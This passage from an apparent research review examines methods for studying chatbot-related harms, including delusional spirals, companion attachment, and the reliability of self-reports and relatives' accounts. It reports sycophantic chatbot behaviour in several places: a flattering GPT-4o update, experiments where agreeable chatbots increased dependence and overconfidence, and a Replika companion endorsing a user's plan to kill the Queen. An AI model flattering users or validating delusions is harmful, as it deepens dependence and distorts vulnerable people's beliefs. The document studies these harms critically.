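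Researchers cannot estimate how common a harm is from a sample of people recruited because they experienced it, however large the sample. This applies to Chandra and colleagues, who surveyed only people who had had a bad experience with a chatbot, and to Yang and colleagues, who interviewed only people who had been in a spiral.

The percentages in these studies also describe only the people sampled. In Ajmani and colleagues' study, 79% of participants were satisfied, but the share could differ among all people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. Someone who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and forgot about it would be unlikely to spend 45 minutes writing about it. People whose crisis ended in death could not take part, though four of the second-hand accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study describe a death by suicide.

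Cause is also hard to establish from people's accounts, even when they remember the order of events correctly. Suppose a man starts talking to a chatbot at night, sleeps less, and comes to believe that he has made a great discovery. The chatbot may have encouraged the belief and kept him awake. Or he may have been entering a manic episode, which made him sleepless, talkative and confident, and the chatbot was simply what he talked to. Both may be true. Of the 95 first-hand accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study, 52 mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis from before the episode. These diagnoses make it more plausible that illness played a part, but they do not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because chatbots could be most dangerous to people who are already vulnerable.

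In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier chats. Either change could have caused more spirals. But Morrin and colleagues point out that the number of people using chatbots was also growing. The support group's form also opened in August 2025, and people may have been more likely to report recent harm than harm from two years before.

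A comparison group would help separate these explanations. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combines interviews with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare groups that the researchers did not assign at random. They can show whether companion users changed more than similar people did, but those users may have differed in ways the data doesn't capture.

Researchers don't need a comparison group or a representative sample to show that an assumption sometimes fails. If a safety team assumes that users in crisis will call the helpline a chatbot recommends, one user who became frustrated and went to sleep instead is enough to show that some won't. None of the 53 accounts includes a call, so the team should find out how often users call at all.

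## What does phenomenological research add?

Phenomenological research is the disciplined description of what an experience is like for the person who has it. If an interviewer asks Ruth why she sent the message, she will give reasons: she was tired, the chatbot sounded certain, and Daniel had been cold all week. A phenomenological researcher would leave those reasons for later and ask what it was like to read the word "abusive" on the screen. It might have come as a shock, or felt like a name for something she had known for months. While describing that experience, the researcher takes no position on whether Ruth was right about Daniel or what made her act.

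Many AI safeguards depend on assumptions about what users experience. Reminders that the user is talking to a machine, for example, are based on the assumptions that the user has lost sight of this and that remembering it will change how the conversation feels.

### Suspending judgment

The philosopher Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology at the start of the twentieth century. In everyday life, people assume that the world exists whether or not anyone is looking at it, and they attend to things rather than to how things appear to them. Husserl called this the natural attitude and proposed suspending it, a step he called the epoché. Someone who does this stops relying on the assumption for a while, without doubting that the world exists, so that they can examine how things appear.

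Psychologists use a modified version of this suspension. Englander and Morley (2021) explain in *Phenomenological psychology and qualitative research* that a philosopher may set everyday beliefs aside altogether, but a psychologist wants to study them. They compare the psychologist to an anthropologist who joins in village life while still observing it. The researcher also holds back explanations. If a man says his chatbot was hurt when he logged off, calling this anthropomorphism may be correct, but it could end the inquiry before the researcher learns what made the chatbot seem hurt, such as the wording of a reply or a pause before it. The suspension applies only to the description, and a researcher who learns that a participant is in danger still has to act.

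### Four methods

The American psychologist Amedeo Giorgi began developing his descriptive method in the 1960s. Participants describe a concrete situation they have lived through, and the researcher analyses the description in five steps:

1. Read the whole description several times.
2. Adopt the phenomenological attitude, suspending judgment and explanation.
3. Divide the text wherever its meaning shifts.
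4. Restate each part to bring out its psychological meaning, imagining variations to see which features are essential.
5. Combine the results into a general structure of the experience.

If Ruth said, "I copied it over before I could change my mind", the researcher might write that she used the draft to act before her doubts returned. The Psychologist, a British magazine, compares the method to distillation, because the analyst gradually removes everything that isn't essential. Giorgi recommended at least three participants.

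Giorgi's method doesn't require interviews. Englander and Morley describe a chess study in which one player spoke his thoughts into a recorder while his opponent's ears were covered. The same approach would suit chatbot users, who can think aloud without their words reaching the chatbot.

Interpretative phenomenological analysis (IPA), which the British psychologist Jonathan Smith developed in the 1990s, gives more weight to how people make sense of what happened to them. *One Can Have All Sorts of Good Intentions*, a study of couples, followed the usual steps. The researchers read each transcript line by line, made detailed notes and developed themes from the participant's own words. They finished analysing each person's account before comparing it with others. If Ruth said that the message "wasn't really from me", an IPA researcher might consider whether she was describing how it felt to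 send it or denying blame. IPA studies often have fewer than a dozen participants.

The French researcher Claire Petitmengin developed the micro-phenomenological interview, which concentrates on a single moment, ideally lasting a few seconds. Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues (2022), in *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview*, show how it works:

1. The interviewer helps the person return to the start of the moment by asking where they were, how they were sitting, and what they could see and hear.
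2. The person describes the moment from start to finish, with prompts such as "What happened then?"
3. The interviewer repeats the account in the person's own words and invites corrections.
4. They go back over parts of it, with the interviewer asking how each thing happened but never why, because "why" invites speculation.

*Emotional Influences on Cognitive Flexibility Depend on Individual Differences* calls questions that don't suggest an answer "content-empty". After the interview, the researcher removes comments, doubtful statements and answers that the interviewer may have prompted, then puts the remaining statements in the order the experience happened and compares them with other people's.

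Heimann interviewed her colleague Boelsbjerg about the 40 seconds or so that Boelsbjerg had just spent choosing two memories. The interview took about three and a half hours. Early on, Boelsbjerg said that one memory was of an interview she had used in a presentation. When Heimann asked how this had figured in her choice, Boelsbjerg realised that she had probably thought of the presentation only afterwards, so the researchers excluded that detail.

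Such interviews can be much shorter, averaging 33 minutes in *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, which adapted the method. Heimann and colleagues held five interviews, while *I am feeling tension in my whole body*, a study of empathy for pain, included 28 phenomenological interviews.

Psychiatrists have a more structured tool, the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE), which Josef Parnas and colleagues published in 2005. It covers 57 kinds of disturbance in a person's sense of self, in five areas:

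- thinking
- self-awareness and presence
- bodily experience
- the boundary between self and others
- changes in outlook on life

The interviewer asks for examples in the person's own words, then rates whether each disturbance is present and how severe it is. Because the interview produces scores, researchers can use it with dozens of patients or more and check whether raters agree.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the kind of case in which the EASE could be useful. A 30-year-old software developer spent hours a day confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. It said what she wished her husband would say, and she came to believe that he was secretly writing the replies. She also felt that it knew her thoughts before she typed them. An EASE interviewer would ask whether her thoughts had stopped feeling private or no longer seemed to be her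 own, and when this began. If it began before she used the chatbot, that would suggest her illness did too. No published study appears to have used the EASE with people whose delusions involve chatbots.

### Knowing she was not real

In the study by Vecchione and colleagues, a man who had created a romantic companion on ChatGPT said his brain knew he was talking to a program, but "your heart rate still goes up when you talk to her".

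A classifier would record only what appeared in the chat, so it would miss his heartbeat unless he mentioned it. Suppose he typed another remark he made to the researchers: "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here". A classifier like the one Sharma and colleagues used would probably rate his attachment as moderate or severe, but it would have no reason to flag a false belief about the companion, because he had said she was not real.

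Thematic coding of his interview would record more. Vecchione and colleagues discuss the remark about his heart rate under the heading "Attachment and Dependency". *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots as companions and assistants, has a code that might also apply, "bounded personhood", which covers ambivalence about whether a chatbot is a person. Either label lets researchers compare him with other users, but neither shows how the knowledge and the excitement fitted together.

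A phenomenological interviewer would notice that he was speaking generally, about what happens "when you talk to her", and would ask him to choose one conversation. Where was he just before she replied? What happened as he read the reply? How did he notice his heart, and where did he feel it? The interviewer would then ask whether he was aware at any moment that she was a program and, if so, how that awareness appeared to him. He might have thought it in words, had only a vague sense of it, or not thought of it until the interview.

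These invented answers show why the difference matters for a safeguard that only reminds people they are talking to a machine:

| What he might say | What a reminder would probably do |
|---|---|
| "I'd forgotten what she was until I put the phone down." | Bring back the knowledge when he needs it |
| "I knew the whole time, and my heart raced anyway." | Tell him nothing new |
| "Knowing was the worst part, because I wanted to hold her." | Hurt him, perhaps without weakening the attachment |

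The transcripts might be identical in all three cases, and a thematic coder could reasonably give all three answers the same label. A company that counted how often it showed reminders, or even how often users acknowledged them, would not learn which case was most common.

A smartwatch could show whether his heart rate really rose. *Emotional Influences on Cognitive Flexibility Depend on Individual Differences* combines this kind of interview with physiological measurement. But a faster pulse could be excitement or dread, so the researcher would still have to ask him which he felt.

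### How users experience AI companions

Many researchers describe their studies as being about "lived experience" but don't use a phenomenological method. *Digital Companionship*, for example, uses reflexive thematic analysis, which looks for patterns across participants. De Ruiter (2026) does use a phenomenological method, interpretative phenomenological analysis (IPA), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*. She interviewed six users of Replika, a companion app, and five users of ChatGPT, all of whom considered their AI companion an important part of their life. Eight were in a romantic relationship with it, and four of them were married to a human. She interviewed each participant for about an hour, then for about half an hour three to eight weeks later.

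De Ruiter asked whether people feel resentment, guilt or gratitude towards an AI companion, as they would towards someone who can mean well or ill. She found that they moved back and forth between treating it as someone and as something. Chloe, a married woman in her forties, had considered the AI a tool and had not wanted to fall in love with it. "My brain bypasses the understanding of what it is", she said. When it hurt her feelings, she could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but she asked it whether it really saw her that way. Another participant, Emma, said her body reacted when her companion's voice sounded distressed.

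Understanding the technology did change some people's responses. Sabrina excused her companion for forgetting things because she knew how ChatGPT's memory worked, but was less forgiving when her husband forgot. Georgia sometimes got angry when her companion told her something untrue, then reminded herself that it was built to strengthen their relationship. A well-timed reminder from the company might help people like Georgia.

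Chloe's experience shows how a safeguard can go wrong. She persuaded her companion to have an erotic conversation while the app displayed content warnings. The next day she felt that she had exploited him, and she apologised: "I'm so sorry for pushing your boundaries". The warnings had strengthened that feeling, as she had taken them partly as evidence of what he wanted. She and the companion later developed a poetic language that didn't trigger the warnings. A company that counted warnings would have seen the number fall and might have thought the safeguard was working.

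De Ruiter was not studying harm, and many of her participants valued these relationships. She recruited most of them from online groups, such as a Reddit forum called MyBoyfriendIsAI, so people who were distressed when they left a companion were unlikely to take part. Phenomenological studies of people who use chatbots for work or occasional advice seem to be rare, but they would show whether the same split between knowing and feeling occurs without a long attachment.

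### Philosophical accounts of delusion

Most phenomenological writing about AI and delusions is theory, which can suggest what to ask people but isn't evidence of how they answer. The word "phenomenology" can also mislead, because psychiatrists use it for a description of symptoms too. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, cites several papers as describing the phenomenology of AI-associated delusions, including a perspective article with a computer simulation.

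The best-known example is Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). It builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook and consults it almost automatically. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler argues that the more accessible, trusted and personalised an aid is, the more a person's thinking is spread across the person and the aid. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations meets these conditions well, so if it tells Otto about a favourite museum that doesn't exist, it gives him false information and also distorts his remembering.

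A chatbot can also build on a delusion that the user already has. Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed that he was an assassin from the Star Wars universe. His Replika companion, Sarai, told him that his plan was wise, and when he asked whether it still loved him, it replied, "Absolutely I do". Osler argues that people rely on others to confirm what is real, as when someone hears a ringing noise and asks their partner whether they hear it too. Sarai seemed to offer Chail this kind of confirmation, whereas a notebook could only have stored his plan.

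According to Osler, Chail did not have to believe that Sarai was a person. She argues that people can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-Other" while knowing that it is a machine, and de Ruiter's participants described much the same experience. If she is right, a reminder that the chatbot is a machine could correct a user's beliefs about it without making its apparent agreement any less persuasive.

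Osler collected no new data, although Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* presented her argument as a finding. She infers what the conversations meant to Chail from published accounts, including the court case. Chail was also depressed and hearing voices. Saying that the delusion was spread across Chail and Sarai may also add little to the simpler claim that Sarai reinforced it. The idea that a chatbot's replies feel like confirmation from a second person is easier to test, because researchers could ask people who have recovered from a delusional spiral to describe the moment they read such a reply.

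*Speaking to no one* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) explains why reminders might fail. Everything about the conversation suggests that someone is there, but nobody is. An emotionally invested user is therefore in a double bind, a situation in which every response has a drawback. Leaving feels like abandoning someone, but staying requires the user to set aside the knowledge that no one is there. The user can escape the contradiction by reinterpreting the reminder. In the paper's invented example, a chatbot says that it doesn't understand things as people do and that it follows guidelines, and the user concludes that it is being restricted.

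Some researchers propose banning phrases such as "I care" from chatbots' replies. Brosnahan and Lipińska doubt this would be enough, because even "I think" implies a speaker. They describe their argument as philosophical rather than empirical, and it doesn't establish how often reminders fail. The strongest support for it here is Chloe's account, in which a warning became part of the relationship. But she is one person, and the warning was about sexual content, not whether her companion was a machine.

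Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, draw on a distinction between judging that something is real and feeling that it is. They say that in schizophrenia the feeling often fails, so a person still recognises the world but no longer feels fully part of it. They suggest that immersion in chatbot conversations might weaken this feeling in vulnerable people, though they make no causal claim. They also recommend building "reality-testing" prompts into chatbots, but by their own distinction such prompts address the user's judgment and may do little for someone whose feeling of reality has failed.

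### Is it phenomenology at all?

Scholars disagree about which of these methods count as phenomenological. In an exchange in the journal *Qualitative Health Research* between 2017 and 2019, Max van Manen, who has his own phenomenological method, argued that IPA is psychology because it studies how particular people make sense of their lives, not the meaning of an experience as they live through it. Smith replied that close attention to personal experience is phenomenological. The philosopher Dan Zahavi then argued that both had misunderstood phenomenology. He sees it as an inquiry into how mind and world are related, and does not think a vivid description of someone's feelings qualifies.

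Zahavi is less strict about what other researchers should do. He thinks they can ignore the epoché and should use phenomenology's concepts to ask better questions, and he co-wrote the EASE. *Bridging consciousness and AI* also argues that the epoché is dispensable, but this was convenient for its authors, who used ChatGPT in their analysis and held that an AI cannot perform the epoché. Giorgi is stricter. In *Difficulties Encountered in the Application of the Phenomenological Method*, he reviews several dissertations and complains that researchers' steps often don't follow phenomenological logic.

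A safety team doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it should consider what questions a researcher asked rather than rely on the study's label. De Ruiter coded her transcripts with a codebook based partly on themes chosen in advance, which is unusual for IPA. But she got the descriptions that make her study useful by asking participants whether they had felt guilty towards their companion, then asking for a particular moment and what the guilt was like.

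### Few participants and one interpreter

Small samples are a more serious problem. If one in ten companion users had a certain reaction, a random group of 11 would include none of them 31% of the time. Agreement within a small group can also mislead. All five people in the study by Heimann and colleagues described a bodily feeling when they recalled a good interview. They were not a random sample, since all five were experienced users of the method and helped to write the paper. Even if they had been, the share in the wider population could be as low as 55%.

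Phenomenologists reply that they want to know what an experience consists of, not how many people have it. This is a good defence of describing one person's experience in detail, but a weaker one of claims about what everyone's experience has in common, because one more participant might lack the supposedly essential feature. De Ruiter says that her interviews don't support general conclusions about how people relate to AI companions.

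The findings also depend on who interprets them. One of de Ruiter's participants, Tim, said that he loved his companion and then called the relationship "the perfect solution" for his situation in life. De Ruiter takes this as a sign of ambivalence, because people don't usually call a partner a solution. But Tim works in marketing, and he may just talk that way. She also treats his switch from "it" to "her" as meaningful, although she translated some of the interviews and doesn't say whether his was one of them.

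IPA researchers accept that their own understanding shapes the results, as *Next of Kin’s experiences of opportunities and limitations in user involvement* explains. But they can make their interpretations easier to challenge. De Ruiter quoted participants at length, kept a diary about her own views, and had two assistants each code half of the transcripts alongside her. Heimann and colleagues suggest giving the same raw material to different analysts to see whether they find the same structure. Analysts could, for example, separately judge whether the man with the ChatGPT companion was aware, while his heart was racing, that the companion was a program.

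Even if the analysts agreed, the interview itself might have changed the experience. According to Closer to Truth's *Petitmengin's micro-phenomenology*, it is unresolved whether guiding someone back to a moment recovers the original experience or partly creates a new one. After several questions about his heartbeat, a man may remember it more vividly than he felt it.

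## When can people's accounts of their own experience be trusted?

Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer a year later, "It said he was abusive, and I felt so relieved. That's why I sent the message, and it wrecked my life." She has answered four questions: what the AI said, how she felt, why she sent the message, and how it affected her life. She is a more reliable source on some of these than on others.

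| Question | Ruth's answer | How well placed she is to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The chatbot called Daniel abusive | Good on main events, poor on exact words and amounts |
| What did it feel like? | Relief | Better than anyone else, if she describes a particular moment |
| What caused it? | The verdict made her send the message | Often poor, though she can suggest causes to investigate |
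| Was it harmful? | It wrecked her life | Depends on the standard of harm, and on whether she is right about Daniel |

### Remembering events and opinions

Ruth is unlikely to be wrong about whether Daniel moved out, but she could easily be wrong about how many hours she spent talking to the chatbot. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with logs. The correlation was only about 0.38, so the estimates accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. If a user says "I was on it all day", the company should check the hours in its own logs, though the remark may still be good evidence that the use felt out of control.

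People can also misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice tended to move towards the view they had argued for. When the researchers asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group recalled its earlier opinions accurately.

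The same could happen to someone who discusses a friend with a chatbot for three months and slowly comes to dislike her. He may sincerely tell an interviewer that he always had doubts about her. The interviewer would then record no change, and only something the man wrote or said before those three months could show that his opinion had changed.

### Describing feelings

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts people's reports of even their present experience, and relying on such reports has led to some embarrassing failures in psychology. In the early twentieth century, researchers at Cornell University claimed that images or bodily sensations accompany every thought, while researchers in Würzburg claimed that some thoughts have neither. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, reply that people in both laboratories described much the same thing,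 a vague sense of a whole meaning, and that the researchers disagreed about how to interpret it.

Bitbol and Petitmengin also describe an experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of 16 letters. The participants said they had seen the whole grid but could name only about four letters, which made their claim look like an illusion. But when Sperling asked for a single row, chosen at random, they could name three or four letters from it. This narrower question showed that their claim was more accurate than it had seemed.

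People seem to be unreliable when they generalise about their own experience. In descriptive experience sampling, people note what was in their minds just before a random beep, and a researcher later interviews them about those moments. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, people were silently talking to themselves in about a quarter of the sampled moments on average, with large differences between individuals. Their questionnaire answers about how often they did so did not correlate with the samples. Both measures are self-reports, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which is wrong, but brain scans have given the sampling some support. A user who says that a chatbot "always calms me down" is making the kind of generalisation that didn't match the samples.

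Bitbol and Petitmengin also argue, more boldly, that nobody can compare an experience directly with a report of it, because looking back at the experience is itself a new experience. They conclude that it makes little sense to say that reports distort the original. But by the same reasoning, nobody could show that a report was accurate. Safety research seldom needs the fine detail that philosophers argue about. Ruth can correctly say whether she felt relief or dread even if she misquotes the reply that made her feel that way.

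### Explaining causes

Nisbett and Wilson mainly questioned people's explanations of their own behaviour. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

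Another of their studies is closer to what happens in a long conversation. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent (the expected answer was Tide). Memorising the related pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Similarly, a user could mistake an idea that a chatbot introduced forty messages earlier for her own.

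People also blame things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Ruth may likewise blame the word "abusive" because it was the most striking thing on the screen, even if she would have sent the message that evening anyway.

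Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people choose a plausible cause, using theories they share with everyone else, rather than looking inward and observing the actual one. Students who had not read the passage about the crib predicted almost exactly the effect that the others wrongly reported. This also affects second-hand accounts. Ruth's sister would probably draw on the same theories, so if both of them say that the chatbot caused the break-up, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds.

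These studies don't show that people are usually wrong about causes. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Later researchers tried to test the theory by checking whether people explain their own behaviour more accurately than outsiders do. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that this work ended inconclusively. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If a chatbot tells a man to stop taking a medicine and he stops that night, he is probably right to say that the chatbot's advice was the reason. Explanations are least reliable for slow or subtle influences, such as months of flattery.

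### The switched photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people gave reasons, and some could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. The researchers called this choice blindness.

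People's explanations of the switched photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. In the 2006 study, 80 people did a similar task, and the experimenter encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. The participants failed to detect 72.5% of the switches, and a computer analysis of their words found very few differences between explanations of real and switched choices. An interviewer therefore can't assume that a fluent, heartfelt explanation is true.

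Other researchers doubt that so many people were blind to the switch. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Participants picked most of them, including 115 of the 135 they had not mentioned earlier, and seldom picked unswitched pairs. Their pupils had also widened at switches they did not mention, as pupils tend to when people are surprised.

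| | Noticed or reported at the time | With later questions or a guided interview |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 13% of switches | At most 26% of switches in total |
| *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, with 32 people in Singapore | 17% of switches, by 37.5% of people | 75% of people had reported a switch after a general question about problems |
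| Grassi and colleagues | 56% of switches | 84% of switches, after learning of the trick |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013 | 33% of switches, without a guided interview | 80% of switches, with a guided interview |

Ten of Grassi and colleagues' participants said nothing about any switch during the experiment, but most of them said afterwards that they had made up reasons for choosing pictures they knew they had not chosen. Nine of the ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues made the switches easier to notice than a magician would, so their results don't show that the original participants were only being polite.

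That is reassuring about people's self-knowledge but worrying for interviewers, because it suggests people will go along with a false assumption in a question. If a researcher asks "How did the chatbot make you dependent?", a cooperative participant may explain a dependence she doesn't think she had. The Singapore study suggests a remedy. When the researchers asked whether there had been any problems, without mentioning photographs, the share of people who reported a switch doubled.

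Petitmengin tested whether her micro-phenomenological interview would help people notice that the portrait they had chosen had been switched for another. Her experiment, which Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) describe in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, also used 15 pairs of portraits and three switches. Participants detected 33% of the switches without the interview and 80% with it. Petitmengin and colleagues take this as evidence that people can become aware of how they made a decision if someone directs their attention to it.

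The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. A guided interview gives people more time to think and more chances to object, so some participants may have already noticed the switch and only become more willing to mention it. Petitmengin was also testing her own method. Other researchers proposed a fairer test, in which the interviewer doesn't know what the participant saw and so can't steer the answers, but nobody had run it by 2015.

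Someone who notices the switch and says "That isn't the woman I picked" has remembered her choice correctly, but she may still be wrong about why she made it. The experiment therefore supports using guided interviews to find out what someone did, thought and felt, but it doesn't show that an interview can establish whether a chatbot's reply caused that person to act.

### Why satisfaction is weak evidence of safety

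A user's opinion of a chatbot includes how she feels about it and how she thinks it affects her. She knows how she feels, but she may have no way of checking whether she is right about the effect. Experiments with flattering chatbots separate the feeling from the effect. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People trusted the chatbot, but it made them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were in the right. It also made them more willing to use it again.

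Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A company that asked users which chatbot was fairer would therefore get the wrong answer, however many users it asked.

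In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. If people judge chatbots the same way, a friendly tone could make a chatbot's advice seem better, and users, if asked, would sincerely say they had judged the advice on its merits.

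Low satisfaction is ambiguous too. Ruth might give a poor rating to a chatbot that asked for Daniel's side of the story, even if the question saved her relationship. But she might also complain that a chatbot refused to help her when she was desperate, and such complaints can reveal harm. Companies should examine what each complaint describes, and should not treat a lack of complaints or a high share of thumbs-up ratings as a sign that users are safe.

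### What relatives notice

If people can't always see what is happening to them, a partner or parent might see it better. Morrin and colleagues could compare first-hand and second-hand accounts among the 185 they had from the Human Line Project. Of the 90 second-hand accounts, 40 came from parents, siblings or other close relatives, and 27 from partners.

The clinicians who coded the accounts found delusions in 55.1% of them, but they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), and a third clinician settled the disagreements. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who wrote short accounts often didn't say how firmly they held a belief or whether they had ever questioned it. The 55.1% figure is therefore uncertain even as a description of these accounts.

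First-hand and second-hand accounts differed sharply on some points but hardly at all on others:

| | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 28.8 |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 |
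| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% | −16.7 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | −45.8 |

One explanation is that people who are losing touch with reality can't see it. Clinicians call this loss of insight, and it is common in acute delusional episodes. It would lead people to underreport delusions and loss of insight in particular when they describe their own experience. But the 37.9-point gap partly reflects who fills in each form. Someone who reports that a chatbot harmed their own mental health has already recognised a problem, whereas a wife can report a husband who still thinks he has made a great discovery.

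The second-hand accounts may also describe worse cases. They necessarily include all four deaths by suicide, and 26.7% describe ongoing symptoms, compared with 6.3% of the first-hand accounts. However, hospital admission rates were almost the same in both groups, as were involuntary admission rates, at 8.4% and 8.9%. If relatives were mostly reporting much more severe cases, hospital admission rates would probably differ more. Severity alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 53.9-point gap.

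The wording of the forms probably explains much of that gap. The form for relatives and friends asks directly about isolation and lists it again among the harms to tick. It also asks whether the person said the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. The bottom row of the table shows a gap of 45.8 points in mentions of earlier diagnoses. Few relatives and friends mentioned one, and their form did not ask, while more than half of the first-hand accounts did. If the choice of questions can contribute to a gap that large, it could also contribute to the gap of 53.9 points.

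Wording explains the gap in insight less well, because the form for relatives and friends has no question about insight. From the table, I hypothesize that impaired insight and self-selection account for much of the gap in insight, and that prompting accounts for much of the gap in isolation.

Researchers could test this directly by asking both people in each case, such as a husband and wife, the same questions and seeing where their answers differ.

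Relatives can also miss problems that users notice. Compulsive use appeared far more often in first-hand accounts than in relatives' accounts, perhaps because relatives can't see a craving to open the app. Researchers who relied only on families would hear a lot about withdrawal from other people and much less about what it was like to be unable to stop.

### Labels, support groups and lawsuits

Most people have told their story several times before a researcher hears it. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project by searching Reddit for people with similar experiences and inviting them to fill in a form. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten responses, six of which involved a death or a hospital admission. The group later moved to the chat platform Discord, where moderators invited researchers and journalists to contact members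 who wanted to share their stories. Early on, members spent much of their time reading chatbot transcripts and learning how language models work.

A group that discusses flattery and "spirals" can change a member's account without anyone lying. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain their behaviour with whatever theory seems plausible, members may adopt the group's theory. A man who first described a month of overwork and insomnia may later describe the same month as something the chatbot did to him. Different studies can then appear to confirm each other because their participants learned the same explanation from the same group.

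The new explanation may also be correct. People who have been deceived often need someone else to point it out, and reading the transcripts together lets members check their memories against what the chatbot wrote. Brisson also co-authored the study by Morrin and colleagues, although the King's College London researchers did the coding and analysis independently. His involvement is a reason to examine how the group collected the accounts, but not to dismiss them.

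The press selects and shapes stories more strongly. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. At least 42 of the articles mentioned a lawsuit, and only four mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 concerned a death by suicide. These figures describe press coverage and don't measure how often chatbots harm people.

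Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives journalists a ready-made story, with identifiable people and documents to quote. Plaintiffs present the company's conduct as a cause and have little reason to dwell on a divorce or an earlier illness. But lawsuits can also make chat logs public, and logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome. A log in a court filing is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a relative's memory, though lawyers choose which parts to quote.

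Press labels such as "AI psychosis" cause a related problem because they name both an illness and its cause. A person who adopts such a label has decided that AI caused their experience before the interview begins. Interviewers can avoid reinforcing the label by first letting people describe events in their own words, then asking when they first came across it and how they explained events before that. A text message the person sent to a friend before hearing the label would be better evidence of that earlier explanation.

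### Checking an account

The simplest precaution is to interview people soon after the event. Ruth would remember the evening more accurately after three days than after a year, and would have had less time to read about similar cases. But someone in the middle of a delusional spiral may insist that nothing is wrong, and an interview could add to their distress. For such people, it is better to keep whatever they say at the time and ask again after they recover. Both accounts should be kept, because the difference between them is evidence of how their view changed.

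Interviewers should also ask about particular episodes. People are likely to answer "Does the chatbot affect your sleep?" with a theory, but they can answer "What time did you stop talking to it last night, and what did you do then?" from memory. The same approach helps with causes. Ruth can't observe what made her send the message, but she can say whether she had drafted one before she opened the app, whether she hesitated and whether she had planned to see Daniel that weekend. Those facts would help a researcher judge whether she would have sent it anyway.

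Someone close to the participant can fill in what the participant didn't notice, if the researcher asks both of them the same questions separately. It helps to ask what that person saw and heard before asking what they think it meant. "She stopped coming to Sunday lunch in March" is an observation, while "the chatbot turned her against us" is a theory. The participant should choose whom the researcher contacts. Someone who argued with the participant may know the most about those arguments, but if that person was abusive, a call from a researcher could put the participant in danger.

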